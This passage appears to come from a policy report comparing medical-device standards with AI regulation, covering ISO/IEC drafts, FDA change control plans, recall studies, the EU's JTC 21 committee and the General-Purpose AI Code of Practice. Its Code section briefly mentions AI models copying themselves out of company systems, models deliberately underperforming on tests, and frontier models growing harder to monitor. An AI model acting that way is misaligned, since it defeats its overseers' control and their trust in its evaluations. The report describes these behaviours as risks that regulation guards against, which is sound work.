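|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended use | Questions, such as how strongly the result influences the doctor and whether the model can learn over time | The answers |
| Set a policy on acceptable risk | Nothing beyond the general guidance on ISO 14971 | The policy and its limits |
| Choose the team | A list of skills, from machine learning to knowledge of the clinic | Who is competent |
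| Check the data | Lists of possible faults and biases | Whether the data are good enough |
| Test the model | A rule that test data must be separate from training data, and a way to detect overfitting | The pass mark |
| Monitor it after sale | Advice to keep validating a model that learns, and perhaps return to an earlier version | How far performance may fall |

Overfitting means that a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases. The ISO draft explains that a company can detect it by looking for a "significant difference" between errors on the training data and on the test data. The draft gives this test method but no pass mark, so if the lung model misses 2% of collapses in the training data and 6% in the test data, the company has to decide whether the gap is significant.

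The rule on separate data is precise, but a company could satisfy it by splitting one hospital's X-rays into two sets. *AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) cites a review in which models were much less accurate on independently collected data than on held-back parts of the original data. A committee could have required test data from a hospital that supplied no training data, and an assessor could easily check that requirement.

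The company must also choose how suspicious an image has to look before the model raises an alarm. Suppose it tests two settings on 10,000 X-rays, 200 of which show a collapsed lung.

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Collapses missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 900 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| Total harm if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 1,100 | 700 |
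| Total harm if a miss is 50 times as bad | 1,900 | 2,300 |

The cautious setting is more accurate, but the sensitive one does less harm if a missed collapse is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, Haimerl and Reich (2025) found that total risk could rise by up to 196% when the ratio between these two kinds of harm changed by a factor of ten. They also found that most recent papers on medical models ignored this ratio. They criticise the AAMI and BSI guidance for describing extra risks without explaining how to weigh them when evaluating a model.

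Hill is more generous and calls the guidance a detailed recipe. The guidance details what might go wrong, but the company still decides how many missed collapses are tolerable, as it would under ISO 14971 alone. The ISO draft does advise companies to set the model's acceptance criteria before development, as they do with risk criteria under ISO 14971.

### Why IEC 62304 fits a trained model poorly

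IEC 62304, the software life-cycle standard, assumes that developers can check each unit of code against a written design. The ISO draft defines machine learning as learning from data "instead of strictly following a set of specific instructions". A model may contain millions of numbers set by training, and no developer can identify which ones implement the requirement to detect a collapsed lung. A reviewer could approve every line of the training program without learning whether the model relies on signs of the collapsed lung itself or on the chest drain used to treat it.

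Repairing a machine learning model also usually requires more retesting than repairing a conventional program. If a conventional program miscalculates a dose, a developer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and retest the parts that depend on it. If the lung model misses collapses in children, the company may have to add children's X-rays and retrain it. Retraining can change every number in the model, including those behind its answers for adults, so the company has to test everything again.

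Other parts of IEC 62304 apply well to machine learning. A company can record which version of the data produced which version of the model, investigate complaints and look for trends. It can treat a model bought from a supplier as software of unknown provenance. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) begins to fill the gap on data by setting out a life cycle for the data companies use to train, test and validate models.

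A trained model is easier to assess than ordinary code in one respect, because a company can estimate how often the lung model fails by counting its errors on a large set of X-rays. The estimate holds only while new patients resemble the test cases. A March 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew (2025) found that AI programs with strong premarket data frequently did worse in varied clinical settings.

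The amended IEC 62304 lets a company count a check by hospital staff as a safeguard when it chooses a safety class, but that check can weaken if staff trust the model too much. Suppose a radiologist reads every X-ray and catches 90% of the model's misses. Of the 20 collapses the model misses under the sensitive setting, two then go untreated. If the radiologist comes to rely on the model and catches only half of its misses, ten go untreated, even though the software and the written procedure have not changed.

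### Agreeing changes in advance

Most medical models do not learn after they are sold. An interviewee in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024) described approved machine learning as trained and then "cemented". A fixed model is easier to check, but the company cannot correct drift without changing the device, and a significant change may need a new FDA submission.

A predetermined change control plan offers a way around this. The company describes its intended changes when it first applies to the FDA, and if the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. FDA guidance completed in December 2024 divides the plan into three parts, which for the lung model might look like this:

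1. **Description of modifications.** The company will retrain the model once a year on X-rays from new hospitals and new makes of scanner. The model will still look only for collapsed lungs in adults.
2. **Modification protocol.** The company specifies how it will collect the data, retrain the model and test it. The new version must find at least 90% of collapses and raise false alarms on no more than 5% of healthy X-rays.
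3. **Impact assessment.** The company explains the benefits and risks of the changes, such as better results on new scanners and worse results on old ones, and how the protocol controls those risks.

Under the plan, the company can release a new version that finds 92% of collapses and meets the other limits, but not one that finds 88%. It also cannot extend the model to children, because the plan does not cover them.

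A poorly written plan could let a model deteriorate. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the last, the model could lose five points over five annual updates without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. The test set also has to be large enough to reveal small declines. With 200 collapsed lungs and a true detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the company could easily miss a real drop of two points.

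The FDA came up with these plans and proposed them in a discussion paper in April 2019. In December 2022, Congress gave them a legal basis and allowed the FDA to require that changes made under a plan meet performance requirements. When AAMI's committee published CR34971 in 2022, it still listed change control for systems that keep learning as a future topic. A standards committee could standardise the format of a plan or the tests in it, but it could not have excused companies from a submission that US law required.

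### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how these devices perform after sale. It matched 950 devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events.

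This does not suggest that AI-enabled devices are unusually prone to recalls. Lee and colleagues estimated that companies recall about 8% within five years, while Dubin and colleagues put the figure for all 510(k) devices at 12.6% within nine. The timing is more worrying, because about 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Many AI-enabled devices are too new to have had a late recall, which inflates that share, but the estimates that allow for this also show an early peak, with about 3.4% of devices having their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.5% a year over the next two.

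Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 3% of validated devices, they would recall about 8% of the others. Lee and colleagues counted both tests on existing patient data and trials that followed new patients as validation. They adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020, but validated devices may differ in other ways. For example, companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in general.

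Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recall events, but the recall categories do not show whether the model was at fault. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a model is unlikely to have caused. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, though large companies also sell more units, which gives them more chances to discover a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

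*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), a newer analysis of 903 devices, also found more recalls where information on supporting clinical studies was missing. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so the second is only partly independent. The newer study also estimated that incorrect use was associated with 3.3 times the rate of recall, which would fit the concern about over-trust, but the interval of 0.97 to 10.7 includes no difference.

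Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require trials on new patients, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Committees could specify how many patients a trial needs and how to choose them, but only Congress or the FDA could make a clearance expire.

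## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write European standards on artificial intelligence. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) names Danish Standards as the committee's secretariat, and organisations from more than 20 countries take part. Unlike the medical device committees, JTC 21 must write standards that deal with fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as injuries.

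The EU modelled the AI Act on product safety rules. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts the Act with the EU's data protection and platform laws, which did not follow that model.

 A committee that normally settles technical detail therefore has to help decide how companies protect people's rights.

### A request limited to high-risk systems

The European Commission sent its first request for standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so the committee began work while legislators were still changing the law. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request with one that matched the Act's final text. The new request lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, cybersecurity, accuracy, robustness,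 quality management and conformity assessment.

These subjects correspond to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which concern high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, are in a separate chapter that the request does not cover. The standards will apply to a frontier model only indirectly, for instance when a company builds a CV-sorting product on one.

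The Act would also give general-purpose models a presumption of conformity if their developers followed a harmonised standard. But by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

The 2025 request gives the committee considerable freedom over the kind of standard it writes. One recital describes harmonised standards as performance-based, but an annex also allows specifications based on processes or methods. It calls for test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable".

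The committee, JTC 21, may build on ISO and IEC standards if they are compatible with the Act. In 2024 it declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes for the committee's task group on inclusiveness. The decision avoided the problem that stopped the 2019 draft of IEC 62304, which passed in one organisation but failed in two others. It also means a company selling worldwide may have to follow different European and international standards.

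### The main drafts

In July 2026, JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in progress, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. The table lists the documents most relevant to the request. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Document | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (published) | Quality management | How a company controls changes and suppliers, monitors its systems after sale, reports serious incidents and audits itself |
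| prEN 18228 | Risk management | A process for finding, judging and controlling risks |
| prEN 18229, in three parts | Trustworthiness | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy | Methods for evaluating computer vision systems |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Security specifications for AI systems |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias |
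| prEN 18284 | Datasets | The quality and governance of data |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | A framework for checking AI systems |

The computer vision draft is the clearest example of a test method. Testers can show a system thousands of labelled images and count its mistakes, much as they compare a glucose meter's readings with those of a laboratory analyser. The ISO and IEC committee on AI is writing a similar standard for systems that process language. Robustness is one of the ten requested subjects. None of the European titles on Luxembourg's list mentions it, though another document may cover it.

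EN 18286 regulates the company. The catalogue entry for the draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, describes an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The annex is informative, which means it offers guidance but contains no requirements. A company that sells CV-sorting software can use the annex to plan a discussion with job applicants, but the annex does not require it to hold one.

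### The risk draft compared with ISO 14971

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, follows ISO 14971 closely. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* gives its scope, and the contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *oSIST prEN 18228:2026* (2026) shows how the draft divides the work of risk management.

| Step | ISO 14971 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | Injury, or damage to property or the environment | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
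| Set a policy | Top management decides how the company will judge acceptable risk | The provider sets a policy for establishing its criteria |
| Write the criteria | The manufacturer puts them in a plan for each device | The provider follows one process for residual risk and another for overall residual risk |
| Analyse the risks | Identify hazards, then estimate and evaluate the risks | The same |
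| Control the risks | Choose controls in a set order and verify them | Control the risks and monitor whether the controls work |
| Follow up | Collect information after sale and reassess | Apply the process throughout the system's life cycle |
| State a limit on risk | No | No |

The last row matters most. The draft requires AI providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Article 9 of the Act doesn't set a level either. It requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable but doesn't say by whom, so the provider initially makes that judgement.

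Suppose two companies sell identical CV-sorting tools, and 10,000 suitable women and 10,000 suitable men apply through each tool every year. Each tool wrongly rejects 12% of the women and 8% of the men, or 400 more women than men a year. Company A accepts a gap of up to five percentage points, and Company B accepts no more than one. Like the two ventilator makers, both have followed the process, but B has to improve its tool while A can record the risk as acceptable.

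The comparison with medicine fails when the companies weigh risks against benefits. A ventilator can injure a patient, but that patient also needs it to breathe, whereas the women whom the CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects gain nothing from the hours it saves the employer. A court might also find that a gap Company A considers acceptable is unlawful discrimination, so the company needs legal advice as much as it needs estimates of probability and severity.

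The committee could have set a maximum gap for one type of tool, but to do so it would have had to decide how much unequal treatment Europeans should tolerate. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, points out that the standards bodies face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The draft leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

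Unlike ISO 14971, the AI draft has a process for updating the criteria for residual risk as well as establishing them. A company could use it to tighten its limit as better tools appear, but it could also loosen the limit after a disappointing test, which writing the criteria down first was supposed to prevent. The effect will depend largely on whether an assessor asks why a criterion changed.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. It also reports that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. The Swedish standards body took comments from 11 May to 1 July 2026 (SIS, *Detaljer om förslaget*, 2026). The German body took comments from 11 September to 11 November and sells the draft at prices starting from €173.40 (DIN, 2026).

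### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* of January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that most participants still came from industry. The Commission had no official figures, but put the number of registered experts at more than 200.

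Two months later the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 57 registered experts, and people may have joined or left between the two counts. The categories may also overlap. Suppose a committee of 100 has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, public bodies and civil society. Industry has 55% of the members if the consultants are classed as consultancies, but the non-industry group has 60% if they are classed as independents. Company employees may also have been less likely to answer the questionnaire, and the Commission's reply doesn't give a response rate.

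Outsiders cannot resolve this because the committee does not publish its members' employers. Its membership list is on a platform that requires a login, and shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants who use unpublished information from meetings may not reveal the names or employers of others who took part. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations in 2025, the Commission said it did not have them. Even an employer's name might reveal little about a consultant, whose clients could include a large AI company.

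AAMI's practice shows that secrecy is unnecessary, since it prints the employers of its American committee members and manufacturers still attend.

A headcount would not show who has influence, though. In February 2024 the committee held its plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Corporate Europe Observatory suggested this might be a conflict of interest. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath. The venue is weak evidence of influence. A record of who proposed and who opposed each clause would be more useful, but the minutes are confidential.

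Other interests hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions. The EU gives these four organisations a combined total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work, including work outside AI. Participation is much broader than on the American group for ISO 14971.

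The Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. Both points are fair, but device makers are also the main users of device standards, and they had good reason to prefer one that let them set the limit of acceptable risk.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. It based its case partly on *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*, the two judgments that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law.

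The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. In its view, the ruling on public access therefore does not apply to drafts and minutes, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This reading of the judgment is defensible, but it gives the public a right to see the text only when it is too late to influence that version.

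The European Ombudsman noted in April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and participant lists. That question will stay open until someone brings a suitable case.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it does not rule out letting experts from AI companies take part and publishing their employers' names. The Commission's only comment on publishing this information was that it would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

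On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to increase civil society's participation. It also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggests how. It does not settle how many of the experts work for industry.

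### The Commission's checklist

The Commission can pay outside consultants to check whether harmonised standards fit the law. For the AI Act it is relying on its own AI Office and research centre, but they use the consultants' checklist. Three of its criteria bear directly on what a committee can write:

- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and show objectively whether a product meets the law.
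- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

A clause requiring "appropriate human oversight" of a CV-sorting tool would fail the first criterion, because each company could decide what was appropriate. A clause requiring that a recruiter be able to reverse any rejection, with a set procedure for testing this, could meet all three. (Both clauses are invented.)

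The checklist is harder to reconcile with what the committee has written. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, and the risk draft has a clause on staff competence. The Commission could hardly have rejected a quality management standard on this ground, because Article 17 requires companies to have a quality management system. The first criterion is a bigger problem for the risk draft, which lets each provider decide what risk is acceptable. If the Commission applied that criterion strictly to the draft, it would have to ask the committee for a limit on acceptable risk, which ISO 14971 has never included.

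In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft against the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards worked together, and the structure and scope of the texts. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman does not list the problems draft by draft, so it is unclear how many the committee has since fixed.

The review was meant to avoid another late dispute like the one over ISO 14971. Seven Commission officials are also registered as observers, who attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or draft. This should catch legal errors earlier, but it cannot make the experts agree on a pass mark. The Commission accepts that it has no power to dictate the technical content of a standard that meets the legal conditions.

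Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if a finished standard falls short. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if it judged a standard inadequate. It might also issue guidance while companies wait for the standards. The Commission's threat to refuse a standard will be more credible if it has an alternative ready, as with the FDA and ISO 10993-1.

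### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. ISO and IEC published it in 2023, and companies can have an outside auditor certify that their AI management systems comply. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifying organisations.

The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, not how its models perform in tests. A frontier developer could earn one without the auditor measuring whether its models can help someone build a weapon. The certificate still has value, because a company with clear responsibilities and good records is more likely to notice a problem and know who must fix it. Research on workplace safety standards suggests that such systems can reduce harm.

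The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17. It found that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of the management system. The standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses harm to other people. For the maker of a CV-sorting tool, losing a large customer is a risk to the organisation. The company may also care about a woman the tool wrongly rejects, especially if fairness is one of its objectives, but the company chooses those objectives.

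Device makers had opposed the same broad definition of risk themselves, but for AI the Commission had to defend the narrower one. The committee then wrote EN 18286 as a replacement.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286* contains an annex showing how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another for ISO 9001. A company with a 42001 certificate can use these to find out which procedures it already has, so it does not have to start again. It still has to add what the Act requires, and the certificate alone gives it no presumption of conformity.

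### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

The committee missed the first request's deadline of April 2025. The second request, dated 23 June 2025, set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the committee also missed. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a September presentation by the committee's secretariat circulated as a Council of the EU document, gave the new deadline as August 2026. The request's text does not support that date, but it was closer to what the committee could achieve.

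The Commission blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The secretariat's presentation gives other reasons: the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. These explanations are compatible, since someone who knows how to test a neural network may not know how to write a requirement that an auditor can check, and vice versa.

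On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded by postponing new projects unrelated to the request, ETUC reported. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures they adopted in mid-October. A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

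Losing the final vote is serious because, under the faster procedure, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer group shows during the enquiry that a test for biased CV-sorting tools misses discrimination against older applicants. National bodies can vote no and delay the whole standard, or vote yes and let companies use the faulty test until a new version appears. If the Commission then cites the first version, a tool that passes the test also gets the legal benefit.

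Choosing experts who are already active for the small drafting group saves time, but it favours those whose employers can pay for regular attendance. The committee doesn't publish affiliations, so outsiders cannot check whether the group is balanced.

CEN and CENELEC answered some of these concerns in advance. They consulted the consumer, environmental, trade union and small business organisations before deciding on the measures, which they described as temporary. The working groups would see each draft for final comments, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. These safeguards let people object, but they do not ensure that the committee corrects a fault before publication.

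### The law waited for the standards

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, when companies would still have had almost no harmonised standards to follow. On 29 May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the rules, and cited the missing standards as one reason. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

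The postponement spared companies from having to interpret the Act on their own, but people whom high-risk systems might harm had to wait longer for its protection. It also gave the committee an unintended influence over the law, since slow agreement among experts helped delay legal duties on some of their employers. There is no evidence that anyone dragged out the work to delay those duties, but a regulator that ties its deadlines to a committee's progress creates an incentive to do so.

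On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The citation came 41 months after the original request, slightly longer than the last revision of ISO 14971 took.

The maker of a CV-sorting tool can now use a harmonised standard to show that its quality management system meets Article 17, but it still has none for showing that the tool is accurate or its data are good enough. The first standard to gain legal effect covers how the company is organised, which fits the pattern in medical devices.

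CEN and CENELEC planned to open the enquiry on EN 18286 in late 2025, so the standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. If the risk management draft moves at the same speed from the Swedish enquiry of May 2026, the Commission could cite it in spring 2027. That would leave companies more than six months before the first high-risk rules apply. But the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it before the committee has finished.

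## Frontier AI safety rules written outside the standards bodies

While JTC 21 worked on high-risk systems, other groups wrote the first detailed safety rules for frontier models. In Europe, nine independent experts drafted them for the European Commission. In the United States, state legislatures, federal officials and developers have each written some. None of these groups had to win the votes that a consensus standard needs, and most worked much faster than a standards committee.

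### Who wrote the EU code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with "systemic risk" (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these models include any trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission can add other models of similar ability.

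The Commission appointed independent chairs to lead the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists three chairs and six vice-chairs for the safety chapter. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, a medical AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. More than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups, took part in the wider process, according to a web summary, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

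The chairs issued drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each one, participants sent comments and the chairs revised the text. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited a last round of feedback through a survey, working groups and separate workshops for developers. The final version came about nine months after the chairs were appointed, ten weeks later than the Act required.

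The main difference from a consensus standard is that participants did not vote on the Code. The chairs could hear an objection, disagree with it and move on. This saved time and prevented any industry bloc from stopping the text, but an objector with a good argument could not vote against it or appeal.

Developers still had some influence over the text, because a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The chairs must have known that stricter text could lose them signatures, though outsiders can't easily tell which clauses they softened for that reason.

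### What the safety chapter fixes

The chapter is 40 pages long. A developer that signs it must adopt a safety framework, assess its model before release, and send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and assess the model again or not release it.

| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the developer decides |
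|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which other risks count as systemic |
| Tests | They must be rigorous and reproducible, and the testers need relevant expertise | Which tests to run and what result is worrying |
| Outside evaluators | They must test the model too, with two exceptions | Whom to choose, within rules on skill and independence |
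| Security | A list of protections, such as strong encryption of the model's parameters | Which attackers to guard against, beyond a set minimum |
| Incidents | Deadlines for reporting to the AI Office | How to investigate and respond |
| Acceptable risk | The developer must have written criteria and a safety margin | The criteria and the size of the margin |

Some of the requirements are as specific as those in a good technical standard. For example, they set reporting deadlines that an auditor could check by comparing dates. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The developer must then send an update every four weeks until the case is resolved, and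 a final report within 60 days after that.

The security clauses are also specific. According to Samwald and colleagues, every signatory must defend against an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Signatories must also guard against insiders, which under the chapter include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Each developer decides whether to prepare for other attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service.

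Testing is harder to specify. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and says testers should try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can look at more than a score. But the chapter names no test that every developer must run, so the results in two Model Reports may not be comparable.

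The rules let a developer go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, though a developer that offers unattractive terms could also end up with no applicants.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

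The Code gives developers much the same freedom to decide what risk is acceptable as ISO 14971 gives device makers. The developer divides each of the four named risks into tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

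Suppose two companies test whether their models help beginners with a difficult laboratory procedure relevant to biological weapons. In this invented example, 10% of the beginners succeed without help, and 24% succeed with either company's model.

- Company A starts its dangerous tier at 30% and adds a safety margin of 3 points to the result. The total is 27%, so A releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.
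- Company B starts its dangerous tier at 20%, with a further tier at 40%. Its model is already in the dangerous tier, so B has to add the stronger safeguards that its framework prescribes.

Both companies can follow the chapter. Company A would have reached its own tier with a margin of 6 points, but the text requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and account for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards.

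A has to defend its choices more openly than ISO 14971 alone would require of a ventilator maker. It must justify the decision in detail in its Model Report and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to the safety case the FDA requests for infusion pumps. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale and can question the 30% figure, but the chapter gives the office no figure to compare it with. The public may see only a summary of the report.

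The chapter is more demanding than medical standards in its use of "state of the art". Medical device regulators take the phrase to mean generally accepted good practice. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, and applies it to developers' evaluations and methods of estimating risk. This definition keeps the requirement from going out of date but makes conformity harder to check, because an auditor cannot look up the forefront of research in a document and competent researchers may disagree about where it lies.

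#### A shortcut for similar models

The chapter also has a provision like the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company compares its medical device with an older one. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must do no better on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and must not differ in other ways that would make it more dangerous.

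The reference can be any model that was on the market before the chapter appeared, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The older model qualifies even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, and the 510(k) route began in much the same way.

The shortcut saves effort on models that add little new risk, but small increases can add up. A new model that completes the developer's own assessment can serve as the reference for the next one, so risk might build up over several models without outside testing. The requirement for a wide safety margin should limit this, if developers apply it to the whole series and not just to the latest model.

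### The Code's legal effect

The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI calls it the default way for developers to demonstrate compliance with duties that took effect on 2 August 2025. A company that does not sign must satisfy the AI Office by other means. The Code also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

Under the Act, developers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Following such a standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026, but a recital in the Code recognises that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects.

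One measure in the Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk. The Code presumes that they have done so if they follow a set pattern, as appropriate for their risks, such as giving oversight to a board committee. Even this measure needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, interprets it by standard legal methods and turns it into a checklist. Standards committees often leave this kind of work to a guidance document, as the ISO 14971 group did with ISO/TR 24971.

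METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a safety framework template based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blanks for developers to fill in. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence expectations elsewhere.

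The first serious check on whether the Code works began in late 2026. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had recorded, where these affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three non-profits and their supporters urged the EU to build its own capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations". Their concern is reasonable, since a regulator that receives a company's evaluation results but cannot repeat the tests is in much the same position as an assessor reading a risk management file.

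### Three state laws

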